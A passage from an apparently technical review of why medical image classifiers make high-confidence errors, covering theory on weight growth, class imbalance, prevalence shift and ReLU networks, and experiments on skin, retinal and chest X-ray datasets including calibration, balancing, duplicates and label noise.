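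Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, saw the same pattern in a full network, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small everyday photographs. From the 150th pass through the training data, the average loss on the test images rose entirely because of the misclassified images, while the loss on the correctly classified ones kept falling. The network was growing more confident in both its wrong and its right answers, which the researchers attribute to growing weights.

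The theorem of Soudry and colleagues has limits as an account of medical classifiers. It covers linear classifiers, but it applies to a layer inside a deep network only under restrictive conditions. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends it to several classes with a trained offset for each. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on research methods, other theorists have extended it to homogeneous deep networks, in which scaling all the weights scales the output by a fixed power. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, leads to a different weight direction. Weight decay stops the weights from growing beyond a finite length, and training in practice ends after a finite number of steps.

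Developers of medical classifiers, however, usually take a network already trained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it on a small one. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that networks trained in a single pass over a very large dataset are often well calibrated, but tend to lose that calibration during fine-tuning, which passes over the same images many times.

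### Too few images for each feature

A classifier can be overconfident without fitting its training data perfectly. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) analyses logistic regression, the two-class form of a softmax layer, when the data follow a logistic model and the number of cases $n$ is much larger than the number of features $d$. Even under these favourable conditions, the classifier is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1. The gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly proportional to $d/n$, so halving the number of images roughly doubles it.

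Their proof contains a formula for how often a prediction made at probability $p$ is right. If $\mathbf{w}_\star$ are the true weights, $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ the learned ones and $\theta$ the angle between them, then

$$\text{accuracy at } p = \mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{w}_\star\|}{\|\hat{\mathbf{w}}\|}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \sin\theta\,\|\mathbf{w}_\star\|\,Z\right)\right]$$

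Here $\sigma$ turns a logit into a probability, $\sigma^{-1}$ does the reverse, and $Z$ is a standard normal random number. Learned weights that are too long shrink the first term and lower the accuracy. A wrong direction does the same, even if the length is right. If the learned and true weights both have length 2, predictions made at 0.9 confidence are right 85% of the time when the angle between the weights is 26 degrees, but only 76% of the time when it is 46 degrees. The misdirected weights respond partly to features unrelated to the disease, so part of each logit is noise, which the softmax function converts into confidence as if it were evidence. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) similarly concludes that the worse the learned direction, the more random noise a correction has to add to the logits to make the probabilities match the actual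 accuracy.

Bai and colleagues' result assumes that the numbers of features and cases both grow large in a fixed ratio and that training does not penalize large weights. Adding such a penalty generally reduces the error. They also constructed a different function for turning logits into probabilities that makes the classifier underconfident at some levels, so not all classifiers are overconfident.

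### Why the rare class suffers most

The theory so far treats both classes alike. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, worked out what changes when one class is rare. In their model, each class is a spherical Gaussian cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, with the two centres at $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $-\boldsymbol{\mu}$. A maximum-margin classifier with weights of length 1 learns to separate them. On a new case, the logit in favour of the correct class is approximately

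$$\rho\,\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\| + y\beta_0 + G$$

where $y$ is +1 for the minority class and −1 for the majority, $\beta_0$ is the learned offset, $G$ is a standard normal random number, and $\rho$ measures how well the learned direction matches the true one (1 is perfect). On a training case, the value is the same unless it would fall below the margin $\kappa$. In that case it equals $\kappa$.

Training has pushed the difficult cases out to the margin by exploiting quirks of their other features. New cases don't share those quirks, so they don't get this push. The total push is limited because its average square over all the training cases cannot exceed $(1-\rho^2)\,d/n$. Minority cases are few, so pushing a large share of them adds little to that average. The widest margin therefore comes from placing the boundary close to the minority class and pushing most of that class across it. The offset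 $\beta_0$ is negative, which makes new minority cases the most likely to land on the wrong side.

Lyu and colleagues' main simulation used 10,000 cases, 4,000 features and a minority share of 15%, with each class centre 1.75 from the midpoint between them. More than half of the minority cases ended up on the margin. Solving the paper's equations for these settings gives about 61%, compared with 18% of majority cases. The classifier makes no errors in training, but it misses about 25% of new minority cases and misclassifies about 3% of new majority cases. A classifier that used the true centres and class proportions would misclassify about 10% and 1%, respectively.

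With weights of length 1, the classifier's confidence is modest, and few of these errors reach 0.9. But cross-entropy training on separable data makes the weights longer. The next table shows the results of the equations for the same classifier with its weights and offset multiplied by 2, 4 and 8. The total error rates stay at 25% and 3% in every row.

| Length of the weights | Lowest confidence on a training case | Minority cases missed at 0.9 or more | Majority cases wrong at 0.9 or more |
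|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 11% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.9995 | 17% | 1.6% |

If the minority class is the disease, the third column is the confident miss rate. Larger weights push more errors above the threshold, and the imbalance determines which patients those errors affect. A developer looking only at the training images would see perfect accuracy and rising confidence.

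Lyu and colleagues found the same clipped shape in three real datasets, including one of 555 CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs and deer, a tenth of them deer. They ran the photographs through a pretrained network with 512 features and trained only a final linear classifier, a common shortcut when images are scarce. The skin classifier of Xu and colleagues has 2,048 features and at most 552 melanomas to learn from. Its features are correlated, so the effective number is smaller and the comparison with Lyu's experiment is loose.

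The paper's evidence on calibration is weaker than its evidence on errors. It proves the shapes of the logit distributions and that the minority error rate falls as the minority share, the distance between the classes or the number of cases per feature grows. Its introduction also lists as proved that calibration error falls with more cases per feature, but the later section only verifies this numerically, for minority shares up to about 25%. Only simulations show that calibration error gets worse as classes become more unequal. Those simulations first corrected the boundary for imbalance and kept the weights at length 1, so they leave out the growth in the table above. The paper does prove a result for the Brier score, but that measure combines calibration with the ability to tell the classes apart. For more than two classes, Lyu and colleagues offer a conjecture with supporting examples.

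Margin rebalancing corrects for imbalance by requiring a wider gap on the minority side, which moves the boundary without changing the learned direction. In the simulated example, the best rebalancing gives both classes an error rate of about 10%. At a weight length of 4, the confident miss rate falls from 11% to 3.5%, while confident errors on the majority rise from 0.8% to 3.5%. In a further theorem, where the imbalance becomes extreme as the number of features grows, the effect of rebalancing depends on how far apart the classes are. If they are far apart, rebalancing is unnecessary. At intermediate distances, a classifier misses nearly every minority case without rebalancing and almost none with it. If the classes are too close together, no choice of boundary beats guessing.

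### A rare disease needs stronger evidence

A classifier can also miss a cancer confidently when its probabilities are exactly right. Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with prior frequency, gives the odds of malignancy as

$$\frac{P(\text{malignant}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{benign}\mid\text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{malignant})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{benign})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

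where $\pi$ is the prevalence and the first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the appearance favours malignancy. Suppose 5% of the training images are malignant, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. A lesion whose appearance is twice as likely under malignancy has odds of 2 to 19, or a 9.5% probability of being malignant. A perfectly calibrated classifier calls it benign with a confidence of 0.905, even though its appearance points towards cancer.

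The threshold of 0.9 is therefore much easier to reach for the common class than for the rare one. At 5% prevalence, the classifier predicts "benign" with at least 0.9 confidence whenever the likelihood ratio is below 2.1, but it needs a ratio of at least 171 to predict "malignant" with the same confidence. A classifier trained only on the 5,403 moles and 614 melanomas of the de-duplicated HAM10000 would start at 0.898 for "mole" before using any information from the image.

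An ideal classifier with the true centres and prevalence shows the effect on the Gaussian classes of Lyu and colleagues. When the classes are equally common, it misses 0.9% of malignant cases at a confidence of 0.9 or more. At 5% prevalence, it misses 6%. The images are equally difficult and the probabilities are correct in both settings.

Balancing the training classes has the opposite effect. If a calibrated classifier trained on equal numbers outputs 0.9 for "malignant", the likelihood ratio is 9. In a population with 2% prevalence, the prior odds are 1 to 49, so the true odds are 9 to 49. The probability of cancer is then about 16%, and about five in six of these confident calls are false alarms. In the collections of Gulshan and colleagues, prevalence drops from 28.1% in the development images to 7.8% in the American validation set, so a score of 0.9 calibrated on the former would mean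 a probability of about 66% in the latter.

When malignant cases are rarer, a smaller share of a classifier's malignant calls are also correct, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, as in the earlier worked example. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 medical image classification tasks, gives an illustration in which this share falls from 89% to 47% when malignant cases drop from half of the images to a tenth.

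If the developers know the prevalence in both places, they can correct the probabilities by multiplying the odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old ones. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) states that this requires each class to look the same in both places, so that only the mix of classes differs. A screening clinic that sees earlier and fainter melanomas than the hospital that supplied the training images would violate this condition.

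Artificially balancing the classes during training can cause calibration errors that are harder to undo. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews SMOTE, a popular method that creates extra minority examples by blending existing ones. It cites a 2022 study in which logistic regression models trained with SMOTE or simpler balancing methods strongly overestimated the probability of the minority class. Moving the decision threshold improved the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity just as much as balancing did. The review also cites a 2025 simulation study in which models trained without balancing were calibrated as well as or better than balanced models in every scenario, and recalibration could not always fix the balanced ones. None of the 71 empirical studies of SMOTE in the review reports a calibration measure.

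### Inputs far from all training data

The network's architecture is another source of false certainty. A ReLU network, such as a ResNet, repeatedly replaces negative numbers with zero. This divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network becomes almost certain about nearly any input scaled up far enough.

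The argument multiplies all of an input's values by a growing number α. The input need not resemble any class. Because there are finitely many regions and they have flat sides, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The proof rules out two logits having exactly the same slopes, which would be very unusual in a trained network, so one logit pulls away from the others and its softmax probability approaches 1. If the gap between two logits grows by 0.5 for each unit of α, the confidence is 0.88 at α = 4 and 0.993 at α = 10.

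Temperature scaling does not prevent this. If the logits are divided by 2, the confidence still reaches 0.993 when α reaches 20. Deferring cases with low confidence doesn't help either, since these inputs have high confidence. The behaviour depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from the training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those examples. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) modify ReLU classifiers to guarantee that they don't give high confidence to any of the original classes far from the training data. The second paper does this by adding an extra class that receives the highest probability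 there.

For photographs, the theorem is more a reason for caution than a prediction, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues state that the theorem does not directly apply to images. A rare lesion is also unlikely to differ from the training images only in brightness. The theorem does not include the number of training images. A small training set matters only indirectly, because more of the lesions seen in a clinic will be unlike anything in it. Only experiments can measure how confident a real network is about those lesions.

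### What recalibration could remove

Berta and colleagues split a classifier's average loss into calibration error and refinement error. Replacing each output with the true frequency of disease among cases with that output would remove the calibration error. The refinement error would remain, because the classifier gives the same output to patients who differ. For two equally common Gaussian classes, they prove that multiplying the weights by one well-chosen number, as temperature scaling does, removes all the calibration error and leaves the refinement error unchanged. With unequal classes, the correction also needs an offset, because a prevalence error shifts the logits by a constant, which rescaling cannot undo.

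In the simulated example from Lyu and colleagues, recalibration removes about a third of the confident misses. With a weight length of 4, the classifier misses 11% of minority cases at a confidence of 0.9 or more, and an ideal rescaling and shift reduces this to 7%. The total share of minority cases missed rises slightly, from 25% to 28%, because calibrated probabilities favour the majority class at a minority prevalence of 15%. A classifier with the true weight direction would still confidently miss 3%, because those cases look like the majority class. Getting from 7% to 3% takes more training cases or better features.

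Recalibration also corrects confidence only on average. In the earlier example with an angle of 46 degrees, predictions made at 0.9 are right 76% of the time, so a recalibrated classifier would output 0.76 for all of them. The true probabilities for about two thirds of those cases range from 0.53 to 0.95, and the classifier's score does not distinguish between them. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) finds the same spread in its own model and concludes that calibration is "only a very partial fix" for the confidence of logistic regression.

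Recalibration needs held-out images with known diagnoses, and it can correct only for the kinds of cases they contain. A lesion type that is missing from both the training set and the held-out set has no effect on the correction. If the classifier produces large logits for that lesion type, its confidence will still be high after recalibration.

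## Experiments on class balance, training-set size and faulty labels

Theory predicts that rare classes and small samples each add confident errors. Researchers have come close to varying class balance while holding other causes fixed in skin and eye images, but they have not done so for training-set size. None of the studies below counted errors above a confidence threshold on skin or eye images alone. *MedJev* reports accuracy among the most confident predictions, but only for skin images pooled with three other test collections. Otherwise, the studies report average measures such as ECE and accuracy, from which a reader can only sometimes work out how confident errors changed.

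### Graded imbalance in eye photographs and chest X-rays

Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani (2022), in *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification*, built five training sets from the APTOS eye photographs. Each had 1,000 healthy eyes and 200, 400, 600, 800 or 1,000 eyes with diabetic retinopathy. The test set was always the same 300 healthy and 300 diseased eyes. The network, a DenseNet-121 pretrained on everyday photographs, had performed best of four candidates on the balanced set.

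After training, the team recalibrated the disease scores with three methods and kept the best for each training set. The simplest, Platt scaling, passes every score through an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers. They turned the scores into diagnoses using both a decision threshold of 0.5 and one tuned to balance sensitivity against false alarms. They graded the diagnoses with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing.

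| Diseased eyes in training | Share of training set | ECE before and after calibration | MCC at 0.5, before and after | MCC at tuned threshold, before and after | Tuned threshold before calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17% | 0.212, 0.033 | 0.557, 0.631 | 0.631, 0.631 | 0.21 |
| 600 | 38% | 0.106, 0.041 | 0.722, 0.722 | 0.741, 0.741 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.052, 0.028 | 0.673, 0.685 | 0.680, 0.680 | 0.47 |

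The uncalibrated ECE is four times as high with 200 diseased eyes as with 1,000. For the most imbalanced network, calibration helped at a threshold of 0.5 but added nothing once the threshold was tuned. At 0.5, the reported accuracy and F-score imply that calibration reduced missed diseased eyes from 152 to 80 of 300 and raised false alarms from 3 to 33. Lowering the threshold to 0.21 on the uncalibrated scores gave 74 misses and 38 false alarms. Platt's curve always rises, so it leaves the patients in the same order, and every threshold on the calibrated scores has an equivalent on the uncalibrated ones.

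The tuned thresholds are close to the share of diseased eyes in each training set, as Bayes' rule predicts when a classifier learns from one mix of patients and is tested on an evenly split set. Much of the ECE in the first row therefore reflects the difference in prevalence between training and test sets rather than a failure to learn what diseased eyes look like. In a screening clinic, disease could instead be rarer than in the training set. About 8% of the American patients in the validation set of Gulshan and colleagues had referable disease, a smaller share than in any of these training sets.

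MCC depends only on the diagnoses, so it does not measure how calibration changes confidence. Suppose the most imbalanced network gives a diseased eye a score of 0.09. It classifies the eye as healthy with a confidence of 0.91, and the tuned threshold does not change that. If calibration only corrected for the shift in prevalence, it would multiply the odds of disease by five and raise the score to 0.33. The diagnosis would still be wrong, but with a confidence of 0.67 it would no longer count as a high-confidence error. The drop in ECE suggests that calibration had a similar effect, though Rajaraman and colleagues did not count such cases.

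Their chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen give a starker example. A different network, VGG-16, was trained on 226 normal images and only 45 showing tuberculosis. It called all 200 test images normal, including the 100 with tuberculosis. Its accuracy was therefore 50%, and its ECE was 0.324, which implies an average confidence of about 0.82. Calibration raised accuracy at the 0.5 threshold to 60.5%, but at the tuned threshold the difference calibration made was again insignificant (an MCC of 0.319 against 0.306).

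The total number of training images fell from 2,000 to 1,200 as the classes became less balanced, so the experiment did not separate the effects of size and balance. The team chose both the network and the calibration method by their results on the test images, which slightly favours the chosen pair. They report taking 300 photographs of each disease grade, but the public APTOS labels include only 193 severe and 295 proliferative cases, so some images must have appeared twice or come from elsewhere. The network trained on 600 diseased eyes beat the one trained on 1,000, which suggests that chance differences between single training runs were large.

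Xia, Dang and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-aware Health Diagnostics via Class-balanced Evidential Deep Learning*, examined the uncertainty of wrong predictions class by class. They used everyday photographs from CIFAR-10 and an evidential network, which outputs an amount of evidence for each class and reports high uncertainty when there is little evidence. After balanced training, the network was less certain when wrong than when right in all ten classes. After the team removed most of the examples of some classes, wrong predictions on images from those classes had very low uncertainty, as the theory of imbalance predicts. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring a confident miss rate, but the result is a plot without counts, and the photographs are not medical.

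### Oversampling and class weights

Developers usually respond to imbalance by showing the network images from rare classes more often (oversampling) or by giving them more weight in the loss (class weights). Balancing distorted the probabilities in the logistic regression studies mentioned earlier, but it lowered ECE in a deep network for skin lesions.

Xia and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 on 70% of HAM10000, tested it on the remaining 2,809 images, and averaged the results of five runs. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 means that confidence does not help find errors.

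| Training | Balanced accuracy | ECE | Wrong less certain than right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61.0% | 0.217 | 0.740 |
| Class weights | 68.9% | 0.159 | 0.784 |
| Oversampling | 72.7% | 0.110 | 0.801 |

Oversampling only repeats existing images, so the number of distinct lesions was the same in every row. The comparison is therefore the best evidence here that imbalance itself, and not just a shortage of images, raises ECE on skin lesions. A likely explanation is that the deep network overfits the rare classes, as in the simulation by Lyu and colleagues, and balancing corrects some of the resulting confident misses. A logistic regression with few features does not overfit in this way, so balancing only distorts its probabilities.

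ECE pools all lesions, two thirds of which are moles, so the lower figure does not rule out inflated melanoma probabilities. Xia and colleagues did not report calibration by class. In Lechuga López and colleagues' models of intensive-care patients, by contrast, giving rare conditions more weight more than doubled the ECE. Whether balancing helps or harms average calibration seems to depend on how badly the unbalanced model was overfitting.

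A lower ECE can also come with confidence scores that are less useful for finding errors. On heartbeat recordings, where the three rarest classes make up 6% of the data, oversampling cut the ECE from 0.179 to 0.071 and raised balanced accuracy from 39% to 72%. But the chance that a wrong prediction was less confident than a right one fell from 0.850 to 0.597. The network trained with oversampling made fewer errors on rare heartbeats, but its remaining errors were nearly as confident as its correct answers. A clinic that defers uncertain cases to a doctor would therefore catch a smaller share of the network's errors.

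Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, but it does not settle the matter because they did not measure calibration. They removed abnormal images from a collection of bone X-rays until normal ones outnumbered them five to one, then trained two networks with and without balancing, five times each. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

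DenseNet-169 had an F1 score of 0.750 without balancing, 0.755 with oversampling and 0.741 with class weights, and each figure varied by 0.010 to 0.014 between runs. DINOv2, a larger pretrained model, scored 0.725, 0.722 and 0.727 in the same order. On images, these differences are no larger than the variation between runs, although Chen and colleagues conclude that oversampling and class weights consistently help powerful models. Only discarding normal images had a clear effect, lowering DenseNet-169's score to 0.723.

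That study's description of its test set also needs correcting. It lists 333 abnormal X-rays among 2,000, but the reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are consistent only if about 48% of the test images were abnormal. As in the eye experiment, the networks were trained on one mix of patients and tested on another. The team tuned the decision thresholds on a set with five normal images for each abnormal one, so the results are weak evidence of how the balancing methods compare at matched prevalence.

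### Smaller training sets

None of these researchers shrank a skin or retinal training set while keeping its mix of diagnoses fixed. The eye experiment came closest, but it removed only diseased images. Some of the rise in ECE from 0.052 to 0.212 may come from having 800 fewer photographs, but because size and balance changed together, their effects can't be separated. The tuned thresholds closely match the training prevalence, which suggests that balance explains most of the rise.

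The heartbeat data have the same limitation. Xia and colleagues kept all the normal heartbeats, which were 58.4% of the original data, and cut one abnormal type from 35.3% of the original data to 17.7% and then 8.8%. The ECE of a standard evidential network rose from 0.100 to 0.178 and then 0.205, while balanced accuracy fell from 78% to 56%. The second halving increased miscalibration much less than the first. This differs from the effect of size alone derived by Bai and colleagues, in which halving the number of cases roughly doubles the gap between confidence and accuracy. But their formula assumes many more cases than features and equal treatment of both classes, so these results don't test it.

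A direct test would need few resources. It would involve training one network on, say, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 lesions with the same share of melanomas each time, repeating each size with several random selections, and counting confident misses on a fixed test set. Until someone does this for skin or eye images, the claim that small training sets produce confident errors is supported only by theory and experiments with other data.

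Developers who cannot collect more images often make altered copies of the ones they have, which is called data augmentation. *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification* (May, Caton and Dondio, 2026) compares four augmentation methods on the SIIM-ISIC 2020 collection, which has 33,126 labelled images and about 55 benign lesions for each melanoma. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. RandAugment and TrivialAugment apply random changes, such as rotations or colour shifts, and leave the label unchanged. The researchers applied each method to a random part of the training images and trained two networks, EfficientNet-B0 and the larger EfficientNet-B2.

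The table gives the ECE and the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion.

| Augmentation | B0: AUC | B0: ECE | B2: AUC | B2: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.050 | 0.884 | 0.021 |
| CutMix | 0.894 | 0.026 | 0.882 | 0.018 |
| Mixup | 0.879 | 0.025 | 0.870 | 0.020 |
| RandAugment | 0.866 | 0.021 | 0.876 | 0.018 |
| TrivialAugment | 0.880 | 0.018 | 0.884 | 0.017 |

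Every method lowered the ECE of both networks, and TrivialAugment lowered it most. Mixing labels makes a network less likely to assign a probability of 1 to a class, but TrivialAugment does not mix labels, so label mixing cannot fully explain the improvement. The AUC barely changed. A test set containing a tenth of the collection would include only about 59 melanomas, giving the AUC a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than any difference in AUC between methods.

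These ECE values are less reassuring than they look because melanomas make up about 1.8% of the collection. A program that called every lesion benign with a confidence of 1 would miss every melanoma but still be right 98.2% of the time. Its ECE would be 0.018, the same as the smaller network's best result.

The loss function may also account for part of the baseline ECE. May and colleagues trained with a logit adjustment, which shifts the logits during training according to how common each class is, so that the network's unshifted scores behave as if melanoma were as common as benign lesions. Their description doesn't make clear whether they computed confidence from these unshifted scores. If they did, the scores would overstate the probability of melanoma. They also ran each setting once, or at least report no variation between runs, and the two unaugmented networks differ by 0.029, which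 is more than most of the improvements.

### Starting from a large pretrained model

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent pretrained network designs with three older ones on ImageNet, the standard collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. The recent designs tended to be underconfident, unlike the overconfident network that Guo and colleagues described. ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. The Vision Transformer, an older design, was less accurate at 81.8% but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

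If this caution carried over to medicine, pretraining might solve much of the problem. To test this, the team fine-tuned four networks on each of four medical datasets: 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, the 10,015 skin images of HAM10000 and 109,309 cross-sectional scans of the retina. They trained only the last layer first, then the whole network more gently.

The pattern from ImageNet did not carry over to the medical images. On all four collections, ConvNeXt and the much older ResNet-50 were both more accurate and better calibrated than the Vision Transformer and BEiT, a recent transformer. ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring patches, while transformers relate distant patches from the start. Hekler and colleagues think the convolutional approach suits the fine local textures of medical images. If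 the medical tests used the same starting weights as the ImageNet tests, the amount of pretraining cannot be the deciding factor, because ResNet-50 had the smallest pretraining set of the four models.

Temperature scaling improved calibration on the skin images about as much as on everyday photographs, but improved it less on the other three collections. The more flexible methods that had performed best on ImageNet did worse than temperature scaling on the medical images. Small medical collections have few images for fitting a correction, which may be why temperature scaling, with its single adjustable number, was the most reliable method.

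The networks differ in design, pretraining data and training recipe, and the team acknowledges that it did not separate the effects of these differences. ECE measures the size of miscalibration but not its direction, so the fine-tuned skin networks could have been overconfident or underconfident. The team also did not break the results down by diagnosis, so the study has no separate results for melanoma.

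Adapting a far larger model gave a mixed result on skin lesions. *MedJev*, published in November 2026, adapts Qwen3.5-4B, a general model for images and text with 4.4 billion parameters, to choose among listed diagnoses. Its training set included 9,951 HAM10000 images. It was right on 68.4% of 1,512 separate test images, compared with 58.4% for the original model and 60.1% for always answering "mole".

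The model was trained with class weights, and its errors follow the pattern expected when every diagnosis counts equally in training. It recognised 146 of 171 melanomas (85%) but only 628 of 909 moles (69%), and it called about a quarter of the moles melanoma. With some 227 such false alarms, at most 39% of its melanoma calls were right. Its developers describe overcalling melanoma as the safer way to err in screening, which is fair. The model failed to recognise 25 of the 171 melanomas, so its confident miss rate cannot exceed 15% at any threshold, with a 95% interval for that ceiling of 10% to 21%. No version was trained without class weights, so their effect is unknown.

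*MedJev* reports an ECE of 6.18% pooled over 36,286 test cases, of which 92% are questions about figures from medical journals and 4% are skin images, so the figure does not apply to skin images alone. If the model's confidence on skin lesions were off by 50 percentage points, the pooled ECE would change by about two points at most. A large pretrained model may well be better calibrated on skin lesions than a small one, but the *MedJev* results cannot show this.

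### Repeated images flatter the test

In HAM10000, 45% of the melanoma images are extra views of lesions already in the collection. Xia and colleagues divided all 10,015 images between training and testing. Unless they kept all images of each lesion together, some test images were near-copies of training images, which would make any count of confident errors on the test set less reliable.

A network tends to be right and confident about lesions it saw in training. In the earlier worked example, the classifier missed 20 of 100 malignant lesions with high confidence. Suppose 45 of those 100 images were extra views of training lesions, and the network classified all of them correctly. The 20 confident misses would then all come from the other 55 images, so the confident miss rate on new patients would be 36%, compared with the reported 20%.

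Repeats are also common in collections of ordinary clinical photographs. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of Fitzpatrick17k, which has 16,577 photographs covering 114 skin conditions, by 933 medically trained crowd workers who cast 496,377 votes. They identified 3,556 near-duplicates (21%), mostly the same picture at another size or the same patient from another angle, and 613 images (4%) that did not belong, such as diagrams or blurred close-ups. Three dermatologists rechecked a sample and agreed with the crowd in 96% of cases for both kinds. Earlier audits cited in the paper found leaks between training and test sets in widely used skin collections. One of these audits examined Fitzpatrick17k and DermaMNIST, a standard version of HAM10000 with a fixed split.

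### Wrong labels

Some apparent high-confidence errors occur because the classifier is right and the label is wrong. In the worked example with 1,000 images and 30 high-confidence errors, suppose that 30 of the labels (3%) are wrong. If the classifier confidently gives the true diagnosis for 15 of those images, half of its apparent high-confidence errors are labelling mistakes. Wrong labels can also hide real errors. A network that learned a labelling mistake in training will repeat it in testing, and the evaluator will count the prediction as correct if the test label contains the same mistake.

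In Fitzpatrick17k the share of wrong labels may be far higher than 3%. The crowd workers judged 5,346 labels (32%) to be clearly wrong. The dataset's original developers took the diagnoses from the captions of two online atlases, so the figure is weak evidence about HAM10000, whose labels came from two clinics.

The 32% is uncertain. When the three dermatologists reviewed 400 of the images, their majority verdict matched the crowd's on only 67%. Their agreement with each other scored 0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Gröger and colleagues spread the sample evenly from clear to borderline cases, so borderline labels were probably over-represented, which would lower the agreement. Even so, specialists looking at a photograph often cannot agree whether its label is plainly wrong.

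Confident Learning, a popular method for cleaning datasets, flags a label as suspect when a classifier confidently predicts a different one. On Fitzpatrick17k it did no better than shuffling the images at random. It had a 48% chance of ranking a wrong label as more suspect than a correct one, with an interval of 47% to 49%. The best method tested reached 58%. An evaluator who finds a high-confidence error on a set like this therefore cannot assume that the label is wrong, and has to send the image back to doctors without showing them the classifier's prediction.

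### Disputed diagnoses

Competent doctors sometimes reach different diagnoses from the same image, so no single label is right. Most test sets record only the majority opinion. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, argue that calibrating against the majority opinion makes a classifier overconfident. If seven of ten doctors call a lesion a mole, a well-calibrated classifier should give that diagnosis a confidence of 0.7. But every such lesion has the label "mole" in the dataset, so calibration pushes the confidence towards 1.

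They demonstrated this with artificial data in three clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% of the annotators chose one class and 30% another, so the majority label was always the same. Temperature scaling on the majority labels cut the ECE measured against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE measured against a randomly chosen annotator's label from 6.3% to 9.6%. Standard recalibration thus appeared to succeed while making the classifier's confidence less accurate in the disputed cases.

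The team repeated the test with skin lesion images from ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST. Neither dataset includes separate opinions from several dermatologists on each image, so the researchers simulated them from typical rates of agreement. The simulated ISIC dermatologists label a melanoma correctly 73% of the time and call it a mole 14% of the time. They label a mole correctly 76% of the time and call it a melanoma 15% of the time. All ECE values in the table compare confidence with the simulated individual opinions.

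| Recalibration | ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 34.6% |
| Temperature scaling on majority labels | 18.7% | 22.3% |
| Temperature scaling on all opinions | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| Temperature scaling on one random opinion per image | 10.1% | 5.1% |

The temperature that fits individual opinions is much higher than the one that fits majority labels, 4.42 against 1.77 on ISIC 2019. For a prediction between two classes, a raw confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.93 at the lower temperature and 0.74 at the higher one. With a threshold of 0.9, the same prediction therefore counts as high-confidence only at the lower temperature. More flexible corrections fitted to majority labels did no better than simple temperature scaling, so the choice of labels mattered more than the choice of method.

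One random opinion per image worked almost as well as nine, so a hospital would only need to record one randomly assigned dermatologist's opinion of each calibration image instead of the panel's verdict. When only majority labels exist, the team softens them by the network's average uncertainty before fitting the temperature. That cut the ECE from 18.7% to 9.3% for one ISIC network, but only from 17.0% to 15.5% for the other.

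The sizes of these effects are tentative because the opinions are simulated. The simulation gives every melanoma the same 73% chance of a correct label, so an obvious melanoma is as disputed as a subtle one. Under that assumption, no calibrated classifier could be more than about 76% confident that a lesion is a mole, so every prediction of "mole" above 0.9 would be overconfident. Real dermatologists agree on many lesions, and a confidence of 0.97 on an obvious mole may be justified. Tao and colleagues point to two chest X-ray collections, one with three radiologists reading each image and one with five, where researchers could test the idea on real disagreement.

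## Experiments on reducing or flagging confident errors

Developers who cannot collect more images or better labels can still change how a network learns, correct its outputs afterwards, or refer uncertain cases to a doctor. Researchers have tried all three on skin or eye images, but again without counting errors above a confidence threshold. The effect on missed disease can often be calculated from their published figures, and it sometimes differs from the headline result.

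### Weighting errors by how dangerous they are

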